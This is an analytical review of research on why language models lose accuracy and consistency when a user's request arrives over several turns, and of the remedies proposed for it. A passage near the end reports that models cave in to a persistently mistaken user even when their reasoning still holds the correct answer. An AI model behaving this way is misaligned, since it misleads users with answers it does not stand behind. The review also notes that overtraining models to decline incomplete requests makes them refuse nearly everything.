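Liu and colleagues argue that the models remain able to do the tasks but misunderstand what the user wants. They divide a model's work into two steps, inferring the user's intent and carrying out the task. If *C* is the conversation so far, *I* a possible intent and *R* a response, then

P(*R* | *C*) = Σ<sub>I</sub> P(*R* | *I*) × P(*I* | *C*)

The first factor is the chance that the model gives that response to a task with intent *I*, and the second is the chance that it infers this intent from the conversation. In the snowball problem from GSM8K, for example, a model that answers "three hours" before the user mentions the melting has done the arithmetic correctly, but for the wrong problem.

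In their tests, GPT-4o-mini averaged 86.9% with complete instructions and 53.6% with sharded ones. If its ability to carry out a task stayed the same, and it never answered correctly after misunderstanding a task, it must have understood the task in about 62% of the sharded runs (53.6/86.9).

Liu and colleagues also argue that early guesses are rational. Developers train models to be helpful, and the training often penalizes evasive replies, so a model given an incomplete request answers the question that a typical user would probably mean. When the user then sends another fragment without objecting, the model may treat this as approval of its guess. In the pastry conversation, the user never points out that Andrew made no croissants.

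This explanation accounts well for why models guess, but less well for why they keep the guess when new facts contradict it. The researchers support it with an argument from information theory that no model can recover details the user has omitted. That is true of the early turns, but by the end of a typical SHARDED conversation the user has revealed every shard. Given the same information in CONCAT, the models did nearly as well as in FULL.

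They also point out that models of very different sizes had about the same relative loss in the original study, and infer that larger models won't solve the problem. They put this loss at about 60%, but that is roughly what the models kept. Similar training could also explain the similar losses. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), the last two of whom co-wrote the original study, note that developers still train and test models mostly on complete, single-message requests. They also describe the problem as a failure to track what the user wants.

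Liu and colleagues revealed the shards in a natural, logical order, and scores still dropped sharply, so a confusing order can't be the main problem. They also gave GPT-4o-mini a memory tool, Mem0, which stores facts from the conversation and retrieves them when needed. This raised its average score only from 53.6% to 56.5%, which suggests simple forgetting isn't the main problem either.

Their main experiment is harder to interpret. A second model rewrote the conversation as one complete request, and GPT-4o-mini's average rose to 73.9%. The rewriting clarified what the user wanted, but it also removed GPT-4o-mini's earlier replies from the input. Either change could have produced the improvement.

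The equation assumes that once the intent is known, the rest of the conversation has no effect on the answer. Zhang, Cao and colleagues tested a similar assumption in *When Users Change Their Minds* (2026), using conversations in which users withdraw or replace earlier requirements. When they gave models the user's true final requirements, scores improved but stayed below those for the same task given in a single message, so misunderstanding the user explained only part of the loss.

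### Removing the model's own replies

Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) later repeated the sharded Math conversations in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, replacing each of the model's earlier replies with a short placeholder. Accuracy partly recovered. In the conversations that improved, they found that the model had originally carried an invented detail from turn to turn, or had declared the problem impossible because of faulty reasoning.

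*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026), which Laban wrote with colleagues at Microsoft and the University of California, San Diego, reports larger effects. The researchers replayed fixed conversations and had GPT-5-mini write only the last reply, with or without the assistant's earlier replies in its context.

| Task | With its earlier replies | Without them |
|---|---|---|
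| Math | 60% | 85% |
| Code | 16% | 74% |
| Database | 4% | 32% |
| Actions | 35% | 83% |

The researchers had picked instructions on which models often failed, so the scores are low and the gains probably exaggerated. They therefore also ran all 107 Database instructions with GPT-5.4-mini. It solved 56% when given the whole conversation, 69% when given the conversation without its own replies, and 64% when given all the user's messages combined into one.

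The clearest evidence about the cause comes from removing GPT-5.4-mini's earlier replies from the conversation. The model then did at least as well as with a single combined message, even though the user's information was still spread over several turns. For this model and task, its own replies seem to cause most of the harm.

Earlier replies seem to do harm through their content, not simply by making the transcript longer. Huang and colleagues tested this on real conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs. A judge model had identified 96 replies by GPT-5.2 that wrongly carried over an assumption, a piece of code or a false fact from an earlier reply. When the researchers replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length and had GPT-5.2 answer again, the judge found none of the 96 errors.

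That result is less impressive than it sounds, because a model can't carry over an error that is no longer in the transcript. The researchers also reran only the replies that the judge had flagged, and some of those might have come out differently on a second try anyway. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* tested the effect of length better by having a second model condense the transcript but keep its content. GPT-5.4-mini solved 53% of the Database tasks this way, no better than with the full transcript. None of the 340 summaries identified an error in the earlier replies.

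The harm may come from a small part of what a model writes. In 30 conversations, the researchers took 111 passages from the model's replies and generated the last reply many times with and without each passage. Removing a passage raised accuracy by only 2 percentage points on average. But for 16 of the passages, removal changed accuracy by at least 25 points, up or down, compared with about nine expected by chance. For comparison, removing a false statement that the researchers had planted raised accuracy by 37 points.

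These averages may underestimate the harm, because an error repeated in several replies stays in the transcript after one copy is removed. If only a few passages do serious damage, a run's outcome could depend on whether the model happens to write one of them. This would help explain why runs of the same task diverge, even at temperature 0.

The same paper also links a model's misunderstanding of the user to the model's own earlier replies. The researchers had a separate model list the user's requirements, then gave its analysis to GPT-5-mini. When the separate model saw only the user's messages, GPT-5-mini solved 80% of the selected Math tasks, 53% of the Code tasks and 32% of the Database tasks. When it also saw the assistant's replies, those figures fell to 40%, 11% and 8%. Each figure comes from a single trial on a small set of difficult tasks, but the drops are large. Telling the separate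 model to rely only on what the user had written did not eliminate them.

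## Which remedies make results steadier?

If a model's earlier replies cause later errors, a user can discard them by starting a new conversation. Laban and colleagues recommend this: "If time allows, try again." A retry can help only if the model sometimes solves the task.

Suppose a model has a chance *p* of success in each conversation about a task. The chance that *n* independent conversations include at least one success is

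1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>n</sup>

Three fresh starts give 87.5% if each has a 50% chance, but only 27% if each has a 10% chance.

How much repeated attempts help depends on whether the model has lost aptitude, reliability or both. The study's appendix describes a hypothetical experiment with three SHARDED situations, in each of which the model averages 60%. If the example's success rates are the model's true chances, then with three attempts at every instruction the model would solve 86% of the instructions at least once after a pure loss of reliability, 77% after a loss of both kinds, and 60% after a pure loss of aptitude.

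These gains are useful only to someone who can recognize the right answer. A programmer can run three functions against test cases, but someone who asked for a calorie count has only three numbers. Picking one at random will be right 50% of the time, the same as having one conversation. Agreement between the answers helps a little. If wrong answers never match, the user can accept any number that appears more than once and otherwise pick at random, which will be right 62.5% of the time.

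### Repeating what the user said

Developers could try to fix the problem in the software around the model so that users don't have to start again. Lowering the temperature removes only part of the variation. Laban and colleagues also tried repeating the user's messages. They ran GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini ten times on each of the 415 instructions in the four binary tasks.

The RECAP condition adds one more user message to each SHARDED conversation. This message tells the model that its earlier solutions were wrong, lists everything the user has said, and asks the model to try once more. In SNOWBALL, every user message repeats all the previous ones before adding the next shard.

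The table also includes the researchers' hint to GPT-4o that information might be missing. They added it to the system prompt, the background text a model receives before the first turn.

| Average score, four binary tasks | FULL | CONCAT | SHARDED | Hint | SNOWBALL | RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.8 | 84.4 | 50.4 | not tested | 61.8 | 66.5 |
| GPT-4o | 93.0 | 90.9 | 59.1 | 60.2 | 65.3 | 76.6 |

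The gap between FULL and SHARDED is 36.4 points for GPT-4o-mini and 33.9 for GPT-4o. RECAP closed 44% of this gap for GPT-4o-mini and 52% for GPT-4o, while SNOWBALL closed 31% and 18%, respectively. Laban and colleagues write that SNOWBALL can reduce the deterioration by 15–20%, which fits the GPT-4o result but understates the one for GPT-4o-mini.

The researchers regard RECAP as unrealistic because software can't identify a user's last message in advance. RECAP also requires information that the earlier answers were wrong, while SNOWBALL requires neither. SNOWBALL's last message contains the same requirements as the RECAP message, yet GPT-4o scored 11 points lower with SNOWBALL. The extra attempt in RECAP, or the warning about earlier mistakes, may explain the difference.

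The hint raised GPT-4o's score by 7 points on Code, 3 on Database and 1 on Math, but lowered it by 6 on Actions.

Stricter instructions don't work consistently either. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, tested several on the Math task with five models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. Telling the models not to answer until the user had stated every necessary value raised the scores of the two largest, OLMo 2 13B and Phi-4, by about 7 points, but lowered those of the other three by 5 to 13. In another version, GPT-4o-mini checked before each reply whether the user had given enough information, and the tested model could answer only if the check passed. This lowered all five models' scores by 8 to 19 points.

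Each of these results is an average, without separate figures for aptitude and unreliability. RECAP's extra turn can turn a failure into a success but, under the study's scoring rule, can't undo a success. It therefore shouldn't have lowered the best case or the worst case, but unreliability could still have risen or fallen.

### One complete message in a new conversation

Laban and colleagues' second piece of advice is to "consolidate before retrying". If a conversation goes wrong, the user can ask the model to collect everything they have told it, then paste the result into a new conversation. Some users of the coding tool Cursor already recommend opening new conversations as often as possible.

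The evidence for this advice comes from CONCAT, where aptitude was about 10 points higher than in SHARDED and the worst-case score was 34 points higher.

Consolidating also compares well with repeating the original conversation. GPT-4o-mini succeeded in about half of its SHARDED runs. If every task had that success rate, three repeats would solve about 88% of the tasks at least once. Success rates differ between tasks, so the true figure would be lower. One CONCAT message solved 84%, and the user didn't have to choose between three answers.

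The RECAP results allow an estimate of how much the new conversation itself contributes. GPT-4o failed in 40.9% of its SHARDED runs. If the successful runs kept their scores, RECAP turned 17.5 points of those failures, or 43%, into successes. GPT-4o failed in only 9.1% of all CONCAT runs. If each failed SHARDED run were matched with a CONCAT run of the same instruction, at least 31.8 points, or 78%, would be matched with successes, even if every CONCAT failure were among the matched runs.

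The same calculation for GPT-4o-mini gives 32% for RECAP and at least 69% for a fresh message (CONCAT). Both conditions give the model the full list of requirements, though RECAP uses the simulated user's wording and CONCAT uses the researchers' own. The large difference suggests that restating everything in the old conversation is a poor substitute for starting a new one.

CONCAT tests only part of this procedure, because the researchers wrote and checked the lists themselves. They had also already removed instructions on which such a list did badly. They didn't test lists written by the confused model, and it might include its own guesses among the user's requirements. The requirements test in *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* shows that this risk is real, since GPT-5-mini's Math score halved when the model that wrote the list had also seen the assistant's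 replies. It's safer for users to copy their own messages, or at least to compare the model's list with them.

### Rebuilding the request automatically

Liu and colleagues automated this kind of consolidation with a second model, the Mediator, which rewrites the conversation as one complete request. The Mediator follows a short set of rules, which another model derives from examples. Each example pairs a failed conversation with the complete instruction for the same task. The researchers used five instructions per task for this and excluded them from the test. One rule was to collect facts only from the user and ignore the AI's replies.

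The rules given to the Mediator seem to matter. On GPT-4o-mini, the Mediator raised the average by 20 points, while a plain summary of the conversation raised it by only 1 and lowered the Database score by 8. Giving the Mediator the raw examples instead of the rules worked about as well but used 3.6 times as many tokens.

Liu and colleagues ran each instruction five times. They report the average score and a measure of reliability, which on binary tasks is the percentage of instructions with the same result in all five runs. They don't report best-case and worst-case scores, but these two figures limit what those scores can be.

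An instruction with mixed results is one the model solved in one to four of five runs. If *M* is the percentage of mixed instructions and *P* the average score, the percentage the model solved in all five runs lies between *P* − 0.8*M* and *P* − 0.2*M*. For GPT-4o-mini in SHARDED, *M* is 45.8 and *P* is 53.6, so the percentage of instructions it solved in all five runs is between 17% and 44%.

| Model | Average: SHARDED | with Mediator | Same result in all runs: SHARDED | with Mediator | Right in all runs: SHARDED | with Mediator |
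|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 54% | 74% | 54% | 69% | 17–44% | 49–68% |
| GPT-5.2 | 49% | 73% | 47% | 64% | 6–38% | 43–65% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 61% | 82% | 56% | 70% | 26–52% | 58–76% |

For all three models, the lowest possible value with the Mediator is above the highest possible value without it, so the worst case must have improved. The best case may also have improved, but the ranges for instructions solved at least once overlap. For example, GPT-4o-mini's range is 63–90% without the Mediator and 80–99% with it.

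This is good evidence that a rebuilt request makes results steadier, although the models still scored well below the roughly 90% they averaged with the original instructions. The method also needs examples of failed conversations and the requests that would have worked. The benchmark supplies both, but a real product would have to find them in a user's history.

### Marking which messages matter

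*SeDT*, from May 2026, keeps the conversation and adds labels to it. The method gives each user message a relevance score, a weighted sum of three parts:

relevance = 0.6 × similarity in meaning + 0.2 × shared words + 0.2 × position

The first two parts compare the message with a general description of the goal, such as "Calculate and give the final numerical answer". The third is highest for middle turns, to counteract their neglect. Each message's "return-to-go" is the sum of the relevance scores from that turn to the end. The term comes from reinforcement learning, where it means the reward an agent can still collect. The software also marks messages with above-average relevance as "confirmed" and those below average as "uncertain".

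At the final turn, the model receives the history with these scores and labels. If the conversation seems weak based on the scores, the model checks its answer once more. The method requires no training.

The researchers tested three models on Actions, Math and Code, with five runs per instruction. They report aptitude and unreliability for each task, and the worst-case scores are calculated from these. Each pair in the table shows the result without and then with the labels, averaged over the three tasks.

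| Model | Average performance | Aptitude | Worst case | Unreliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 53 → 69 | 65 → 80 | 42 → 57 | 23 → 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 57 → 75 | 72 → 86 | 42 → 62 | 30 → 23 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 63 → 73 | 78 → 85 | 47 → 58 | 31 → 27 |

Aptitude and the worst-case score rose for every model on every task. Across the nine combinations of model and task, aptitude rose by an average of 12 points and the worst-case score by 15, so unreliability fell by less than 4 points. It fell in seven of the nine combinations, but in two of those by no more than one point. The method therefore made the models more successful overall but only slightly steadier, and it did not make GPT-4o-mini steadier.

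It is doubtful that the relevance scores explain the improvement. In the one example the paper prints in full, a math problem about a dance class, the question itself is labeled "uncertain", and most of the differences in relevance between messages come from their position.

The researchers compared real scores with random ones on 25 math problems, using GPT-4o-mini. With real scores, the model averaged 68.0 with an unreliability of 20.0. With random scores, it averaged 60.8 with an unreliability of 33.6. The researchers had also used these 25 problems to check their choice of weights, so the comparison probably overstates the method's benefit. They write that even random scores beat the unlabeled conversation, but they don't give the unlabeled result for those problems. On the full set of 103 math problems, GPT-4o-mini averaged 62.9 without labels.

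Part of the labels' benefit may come from showing the model all the user's messages again at the end, as RECAP does. For GPT-4o-mini, the labels recovered 47% of the gap between FULL and SHARDED, close to RECAP's 44%, though RECAP's figure also includes the difficult Database task. The method adds the labels at the final turn, so the software would have to know when the user had finished, although the researchers write that it needs no assumption about which turn is final.

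### Training models to wait

Developers can also change the model itself. In *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2025), Li, Chen and colleagues from the University of Maryland and Amazon used reinforcement learning. In this method, a model tries many replies, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. In most training conversations, the model received every shard and earned a reward of 1 for a correct final answer. In a tenth of the training conversations, the researchers withheld some shards, and the model earned the reward only if it declined to answer. Training began with complete requests and moved on to conversations with up to five shards as the model improved.

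For Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, the abstract reports an improvement from 62.6% to 75.1%. These percentages are SHARDED scores as a share of CONCAT scores, not accuracy. The average SHARDED score on the four binary tasks rose from 50.6 to 60.6, while CONCAT stayed at about 81. The model also recognized incomplete requests more often, declining to answer 73% of them, up from 34%.

Too much reward for waiting makes a model useless. Li and colleagues varied the share of incomplete conversations in the training of a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B:

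| Share of incomplete conversations | SHARDED score relative to CONCAT | Incomplete requests declined |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 59% | 23% |
| 0% | 64% | 17% |
| 10% | 72% | 68% |
| 30% | 63% | 73% |
| 50% | 27% | 93% |

At 50%, the model declined nearly every incomplete request but also lost much of its ability to answer once it had all the information. Declining is easier to learn than solving the task, so the researchers think the model overfits to declining.

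Chen, Wu and Leskovec also began by training models to wait, using conversations in which the assistant puts off answering, or asks for a specific missing fact, until it has every shard. This raised Llama 3.1 8B's Math score from 44.7 to 55.6, but most of the gap to its CONCAT score of 71.5 remained. Waiting stops the model from filling the conversation with guesses, but the model must still combine facts from several messages.

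The second stage of their training addresses this. The original model receives all the shards in one message and writes a solution. The model in training goes through the conversation turn by turn, producing its own replies, and then calculates how likely it would be to write the same solution. At each token, the training compares the two models' probabilities, *p* and *q*, using a measure called the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

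*D*(*p*, *q*) = ½ KL(*p* ‖ *m*) + ½ KL(*q* ‖ *m*), where *m* = ½(*p* + *q*)

KL divergence is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when the two models agree completely. Training reduces it, so the model learns to answer at the end of a conversation as it would have answered a complete request.

| Math score | CONCAT before training | SHARDED before | SHARDED after |
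|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60.2 | 39.2 | 60.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.5 | 44.7 | 71.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.0 | 58.9 | 78.7 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 82.2 | 54.4 | 77.1 |
| Phi-4 | 89.4 | 61.2 | 82.4 |

The models recovered between 75% and all of the difference between CONCAT and SHARDED, but Llama 3.2 3B lost 7.6 points on CONCAT in the process. The other models lost at most 4.4 points on single messages.

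The training also reduced a failure that early guessing doesn't explain. The share of conversations in which Llama 3.1 8B made no answer attempt after receiving the last shard fell from 22% to 3%.

With a little more training, the models also did much better on Database and Actions. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 31 to 62 on Database and from 45 to 85 on Actions. The extra training used examples from the new tasks and taught the required answer format, so some of the gain did not come from handling conversation better. After training, Phi-4 scored 89 on Actions in SHARDED, well above its CONCAT score of 67 before training.

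Neither training study reports best-case and worst-case scores, although Chen, Wu and Leskovec ran every instruction ten times and could have calculated them. A SHARDED score close to the CONCAT score suggests that the worst case improved, since a model with a high average can't fail often, but the averages don't show whether unreliability returned to its single-message level.

Waiting also doesn't help when the user gives a complete request and later corrects it. The model has no reason to delay its first answer, but it must be able to abandon that answer after the correction. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026), by Chen, Zhang and colleagues, raises this objection to training models to decline to answer. When GPT-4o classified failures in conversations whose tasks the tested model could usually solve from a single message, it attributed more than 70% of them to the tested model's earlier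 replies.

The researchers instead reward the model for a correct final answer and for resembling what it would have written in response to a single complete message. For a reply with *n* tokens, the second reward is

*R* = (*p*<sub>1</sub> × *p*<sub>2</sub> × … × *p<sub>n</sub>*)<sup>1/n</sup>

where each *p* is the probability that the original model, given the full and corrected request, would choose that token after the preceding ones. The researchers report that this worked better than standard fine-tuning and at least as well as training to abstain. The method optimizes the average reward, with no separate penalty for results that vary between runs.

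A small test in *Found in Conversation* suggests that a model trained to wait can handle some corrections. The simulated user first gave false values and corrected them later. Llama 3.1 8B solved 69.5% of 200 such conversations, compared with 71.0% when the user made no mistakes. But these requests were incomplete at the start, so the model could wait for the corrections before answering. The test didn't include the harder case, in which the first request looks complete and the model answers it before the correction arrives.

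## Does the result hold for other tasks, other users and newer models?

Laban and colleagues found one task on which splitting the input across turns did not lower performance. They had GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translate ten-sentence documents from WMT 2019, a machine translation competition, from German into English. In FULL and CONCAT, the whole document arrived in one message. In SHARDED, each of five turns added two sentences, and the model had to translate everything it had received so far. The table gives average BLEU scores.

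| Model | FULL | CONCAT | SHARDED |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 41.7 | 43.4 | 42.1 |
| GPT-4o | 35.9 | 38.5 | 40.9 |

Neither model did worse in conversation. GPT-4o-mini's score hardly changed, and GPT-4o's rose by 5 points. The researchers write that the scores are within 10% of each other, but GPT-4o's rise is 14% of its FULL score, so they probably mean 10 points.

The likely reason is that a model can translate a document more or less sentence by sentence. When two new sentences arrive, the earlier translation is still correct, so the model can copy it and add to it. The request is also complete from the first turn, because the user wants a translation of whatever has arrived. This fits the evidence that a model's own earlier replies cause much of the decline in other tasks, where they contain wrong guesses rather than finished work.

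Some damage could have gone undetected because BLEU compares only short runs of words. Inconsistent names or pronouns across sentences barely affect the score, yet these are the errors that splitting a document would be most likely to cause. Laban and colleagues mention this weakness. They also report only averages for this task, without aptitude or unreliability.

Of the six main tasks, Summary is the most similar to translation. Both provide text in batches, but average Summary scores fell by 36%. A new document can change which points belong in a summary, whereas a new sentence rarely changes the translation of an earlier one. Summary conversations also have about twice as many turns and far more text, so the comparison is imperfect.

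### Which tasks should suffer

Based on these results, Laban and colleagues hypothesize that models get lost when a task meets three conditions: the model has to write something new, the task has several explicit requirements, and the answer cannot be divided into parts that the model can complete separately.

The six main tasks all involve writing something new, so they don't test what happens when the model only has to pick out or classify information. The later study by Handa and Azad comes closer, because its questions have short factual answers that the model can look up. Splitting those questions lowered the average score far less than in the original experiment, as the first condition predicts, but the questions also differ from the original tasks in other ways.

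The researchers discarded instructions that yielded fewer than three pieces, so the requirement that a task be complex enough has not really been tested. Their example of an instruction too simple to split is a request for a program that calculates 1 + 1.

Some answers divide into parts more easily than others. One Database instruction in the paper asks for the names of stores with more products than the average store. In the sharded version, the user first asks only for "large stores", then suggests measuring size by the number of products, and later explains that "large" means above average. Each remark can force the model to rewrite the whole query. Database had the largest loss of the six tasks, at 59%.

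An example from Actions is easier to divide. The user wants a 35-minute playlist with 20 minutes of Taylor Swift and 15 minutes of Maroon 5, which takes one call to the music player for each artist. A model can write the first call without knowing about the second artist, but it has to correct the playing time later. Scores on Actions still fell by 44%, more than on Code, where a new requirement can affect an entire function. How easily a task can be divided may explain why translation didn't have this problem, but it doesn't predict how much scores fall on the other tasks.

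The instructions were all in English and the tasks used only text, and Laban and colleagues leave open whether the result extends to other languages or to images and speech. They also chose only analytical tasks, leaving out creative writing because researchers have not settled how to score it. In a story, an early guess at a missing detail may please the user, so it is not necessarily an error. A model could plausibly lose track of explicit requirements, such as a length limit or a character's name, in the same way as in the analytical tasks, and those would be easier to test.

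### Is the simulated user too helpful or too terse?

Laban and colleagues see their simulation as a tool for studying models and do not claim that it represents how people chat. They call it "a benign testing ground" and believe that models get lost more often in real use, because the simulated user states the aim in the first message, stays on the subject and eventually supplies every necessary fact. Real people misunderstand terms, wander from the subject, give up in frustration or ask for something impossible, such as the solution to an unsolved problem.

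Some of these reasons suggest a lower success rate with real users, but the study's finding is about the gap between FULL and SHARDED. If nobody tells the model that Jay's snowballs melt, it can't arrive at five hours, whether the other facts come in one message or in four. Missing facts lower the success rate in real conversations, but they would lower it for single messages too, and so would impossible requests. The experiment by Chang, Anderson and Hofman shows that people often leave information out, but it doesn't show that the gap is larger with real people.

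Confusion and changes of mind are better reasons to expect steeper drops in performance, because they leave misleading material in the transcript. The Decoder reports that Laban expects such drops when users change their mind partway through. Tests by Zhang, Cao and colleagues support the idea that these changes do harm, but the model trained to wait in *Found in Conversation* lost almost nothing when the user corrected false values.

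The simulation could instead exaggerate the problem. Its user is instructed to be "inherently lazy" and reveals at most one fact per message, while many real users leave out only a detail or two. In the 2025 preprint, Laban and colleagues concede that such small pieces are unrealistic and "potentially adversarial". In the ICLR version, they stress that they edited the pieces so that each was something a person might reasonably say in one turn.

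The experiment with two to eight shards partly addresses this concern. More than half of the increase in GPT-4o's unreliability came with the first split, so even a user who needs only two messages can expect much less consistent results. The rest came from splitting the same request into more pieces. A terse user therefore appears to make GPT-4o less reliable, and the main experiment included only terse users. A real request with one small omission might also cause less trouble than these unusually complex instructions did.

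The simulated user doesn't point out mistakes, and this may matter more than how terse it is. If a model brought up a chocolate croissant that a real person had never mentioned, the person would probably ask where it came from, and objecting might help the model recover. The warning about earlier mistakes may be one reason GPT-4o did better with RECAP than with SNOWBALL.

Users can also pressure a model into abandoning a correct position. Huang (2026), in *Measuring LLM Sycophancy under Sustained Multi-Turn Pressure*, had a language model play a persistent but mistaken user who argued with the model under test for up to 25 turns. The test used 100 questions based on a false assumption and 100 unethical requests. All seven models, four of them commercial systems, gave in more often as the conversation went on. Where the model's reasoning was accessible, it often still contained the correct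 position even when the reply gave in.

This failure, called sycophancy, differs from getting lost because the user argues for an error instead of supplying missing facts, but it bears on how far to trust a simulation. Huang found that a simulated user who adapted to the model's replies exposed more failures than prewritten scripts did, and that short tests underestimated the problem. The simulator in the Microsoft–Salesforce study adapts only by choosing and rewording shards. A user who reacted more fully could rescue some of its conversations and ruin others, so the overall effect is hard to predict.

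Huang, Choshen and colleagues found the same kind of error in real conversations from the WildChat logs, which is evidence that the problem isn't an artifact of sharding. The finding doesn't show how much more often those users would have succeeded if they had put the whole request in one message.

Laban and colleagues also suggest that the drop in performance is a likely reason for low uptake of AI, particularly among novices, who are less skilled at writing complete instructions. Novices may well leave more out of their instructions, but the experiment simulated only one kind of user, so it can't compare novices with experienced users. It also didn't study anyone's decision to adopt or abandon a chatbot.

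### Models from GPT-5 onward

Laban's team repeated the test on newer models in early 2026. According to The Decoder, which based its article on a post on X, the team used the same six tasks, and the loss shrank from 39% to 33%. A repost of The Decoder's article names GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6 among the newer models. The headline says "up to 33%", but the figure is most likely an average, because the article compares it with the original 39%, which was an average.

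The improvement may be smaller than the difference between these two numbers. According to The Decoder, the follow-up compared SHARDED with CONCAT, whereas the original 39% is a loss relative to FULL. Dividing each SHARDED score in the original table by the corresponding CONCAT score, and averaging in the same way, gives a loss of about 36%. With CONCAT as the baseline for both, the loss would have fallen by only about 3 percentage points.

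The original average also includes small and older models. The five 2025 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in that study (o3, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro) lost about 36% relative to FULL and 35% relative to CONCAT. A later generation that loses 33% has improved very little on them.

The largest gains came on the Python task, where some newer models lost only 10 to 20%. Some older models had already done that well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 14% relative to CONCAT, and GPT-4.1 lost 18%. But Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 29% and o3 lost 39%, so other strong models had room to improve.

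Liu, Zhu and colleagues separately tested two newer models on the four binary tasks. DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking lost 36% of its single-message score. GPT-5.2 lost nearly half, assuming it started from about 90%, the average for the models in that study when given complete instructions. The fifteen original models lost 41% on these tasks.

A third, more encouraging result comes from *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations*, where GPT-5.4-mini's Database score was about 13% lower with the whole conversation than with all the user's messages combined into one. In the original study, Database scores fell by an average of 56% from CONCAT to SHARDED. The two tests differ, since GPT-5.4-mini wrote only the last reply in a fixed conversation and started from a lower single-message score. Still, the result suggests that the loss on this task can be much smaller than it was for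 the original models.

### "Weakened" after a year and a half

In November 2026, Queen and Zou at Stanford University published *The shelf life of LLM findings*, a broader check of old findings on new models. They repeated the tests behind 50 widely cited claims about language models on 20 models that eight developers released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each claim, they fitted a trend to the effect size by model release date, then estimated how much of the effect remained by the end of September 2026.

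In their measure, 1 means the effect is as strong as in the original paper and 0 means it has disappeared. They call a claim expired if a fifth or less of the effect remains. Twenty-two claims had expired, 17 had weakened, 8 had persisted and 3 had become stronger.

Queen and Zou place "multi-turn instructions" among the weakened claims. They group it with other structural limits, such as the reversal curse, in which a model that has learned "A is B" fails to infer that B is A. The phrase would fit the Microsoft–Salesforce finding, but it could equally refer to other research. For example, Laban and colleagues cite a 2025 paper on whether models can follow multiple turns of entangled instructions. The category alone therefore doesn't establish that the Microsoft–Salesforce result has weakened.

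Even if it does refer to their result, "weakened" covers a wide range. A fifth of a 39% loss is about 8%, so any loss above about 8% would keep a claim measured that way out of the expired category. The follow-up's 33% loss is 85% of the original effect. A trend fitted across models can also hide large differences between them, and Queen and Zou note that an expired effect may remain strong in some models.

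Two of their expired claims are relevant to the proposed causes. Newer models no longer have much trouble finding facts in the middle of long texts, so they may also neglect the middle turns of a conversation less. They also rarely abandon correct answers when challenged, at least in the original form of the test for this. In Huang's results from September 2026, however, models still gave in when the simulated user kept arguing for many turns.

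Microsoft has published the code and the sharded instructions, and several research groups have trained models on sharded conversations. If developers trained their commercial models this way, scores in SHARDED could rise without an equal improvement in messier conversations.

The delay between testing and publication is a general problem in this field. Turner (2026), in the commentary *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, argues that academic publishing is too slow for general claims about language models and recommends releasing preprints before peer review. The computer scientist Mark Finlayson says in Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* (2026) that AI results can have "a very short shelf life". Laban's team released a preprint within weeks of testing the newest models in its study.

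### Are newer models still unreliable?

The follow-up and the study by Liu and colleagues both measured the drop in average performance again. The Decoder gives no figures for aptitude or unreliability in the follow-up, so it's unclear from the 33% drop whether the newer models improved in their best conversations, their worst ones, or both.

Liu and colleagues didn't report the two measures either, but their count of instructions with mixed results over five runs puts limits on them. If the percentiles use linear interpolation, as in the original study, the possible values for one binary instruction are:

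| Successes in five runs | Aptitude | Unreliability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 60 | 60 |
| 2 or 3 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 100 | 60 |
| 5 | 100 | 0 |

DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking had mixed results on 44% of instructions in SHARDED. Each of these has an unreliability of 60 or 100, so the average across all instructions must be between 26 (0.6 × 44) and 44.

With complete instructions, the model failed in only 5.3% of runs. These failures would produce the most unreliability if the model failed one run in five on each affected instruction. Each of those instructions would then have a failure rate of 20% and an unreliability of 60, or three points of unreliability for each point of failure, so the average in FULL can't exceed 3 × 5.3, or about 16. Unreliability must therefore have risen by at least 10 points in SHARDED, where it is well above the limit of 15 that Laban and colleagues set as a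 goal for developers.

A similar calculation works for aptitude. An instruction's aptitude is never lower than its average score, so the overall aptitude in FULL was at least 94.7. In SHARDED, aptitude exceeds the average by the most when a model succeeds in two runs out of five, where the difference is 100 − 40 = 60 points. Only the 44% of instructions with mixed results can have any difference at all. The model's average score in SHARDED was 60.8, which gives

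*A*<sub>SHARDED</sub> ≤ 60.8 + 0.6 × 44 = 87

Aptitude therefore fell by at least 7 points. This newer reasoning model shows the same two changes as the original study, lower aptitude and higher unreliability, but the measured values are minimums and the ratio between the changes is unknown. The earlier objection still applies, because a general fall in the chance of success could produce both.

For GPT-5.2, which had mixed results on 53% of instructions, the same method gives an unreliability between 32 and 53 in SHARDED. Most of the original models were between 44 and 50, so GPT-5.2 may have been just as unreliable or noticeably more reliable.

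The same model's unreliability varies with the experimental setup. GPT-4o-mini's unreliability was 49 in the original experiment. Results from Liu and colleagues imply a figure between 27 and 46, and *SeDT* reported an average of 23 on three of the tasks. Both later studies used five runs instead of ten, which tends to lower measured unreliability, and *SeDT* left out the Database task. Those differences may not account for the whole gap, so the original 112% increase does not carry over to every similar test.

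Handa and Azad measured aptitude and unreliability directly on newer models, including Gemma-4-31B, but with questions that the models could research. Aptitude fell and unreliability rose, as in the original study, but both changes were much smaller.
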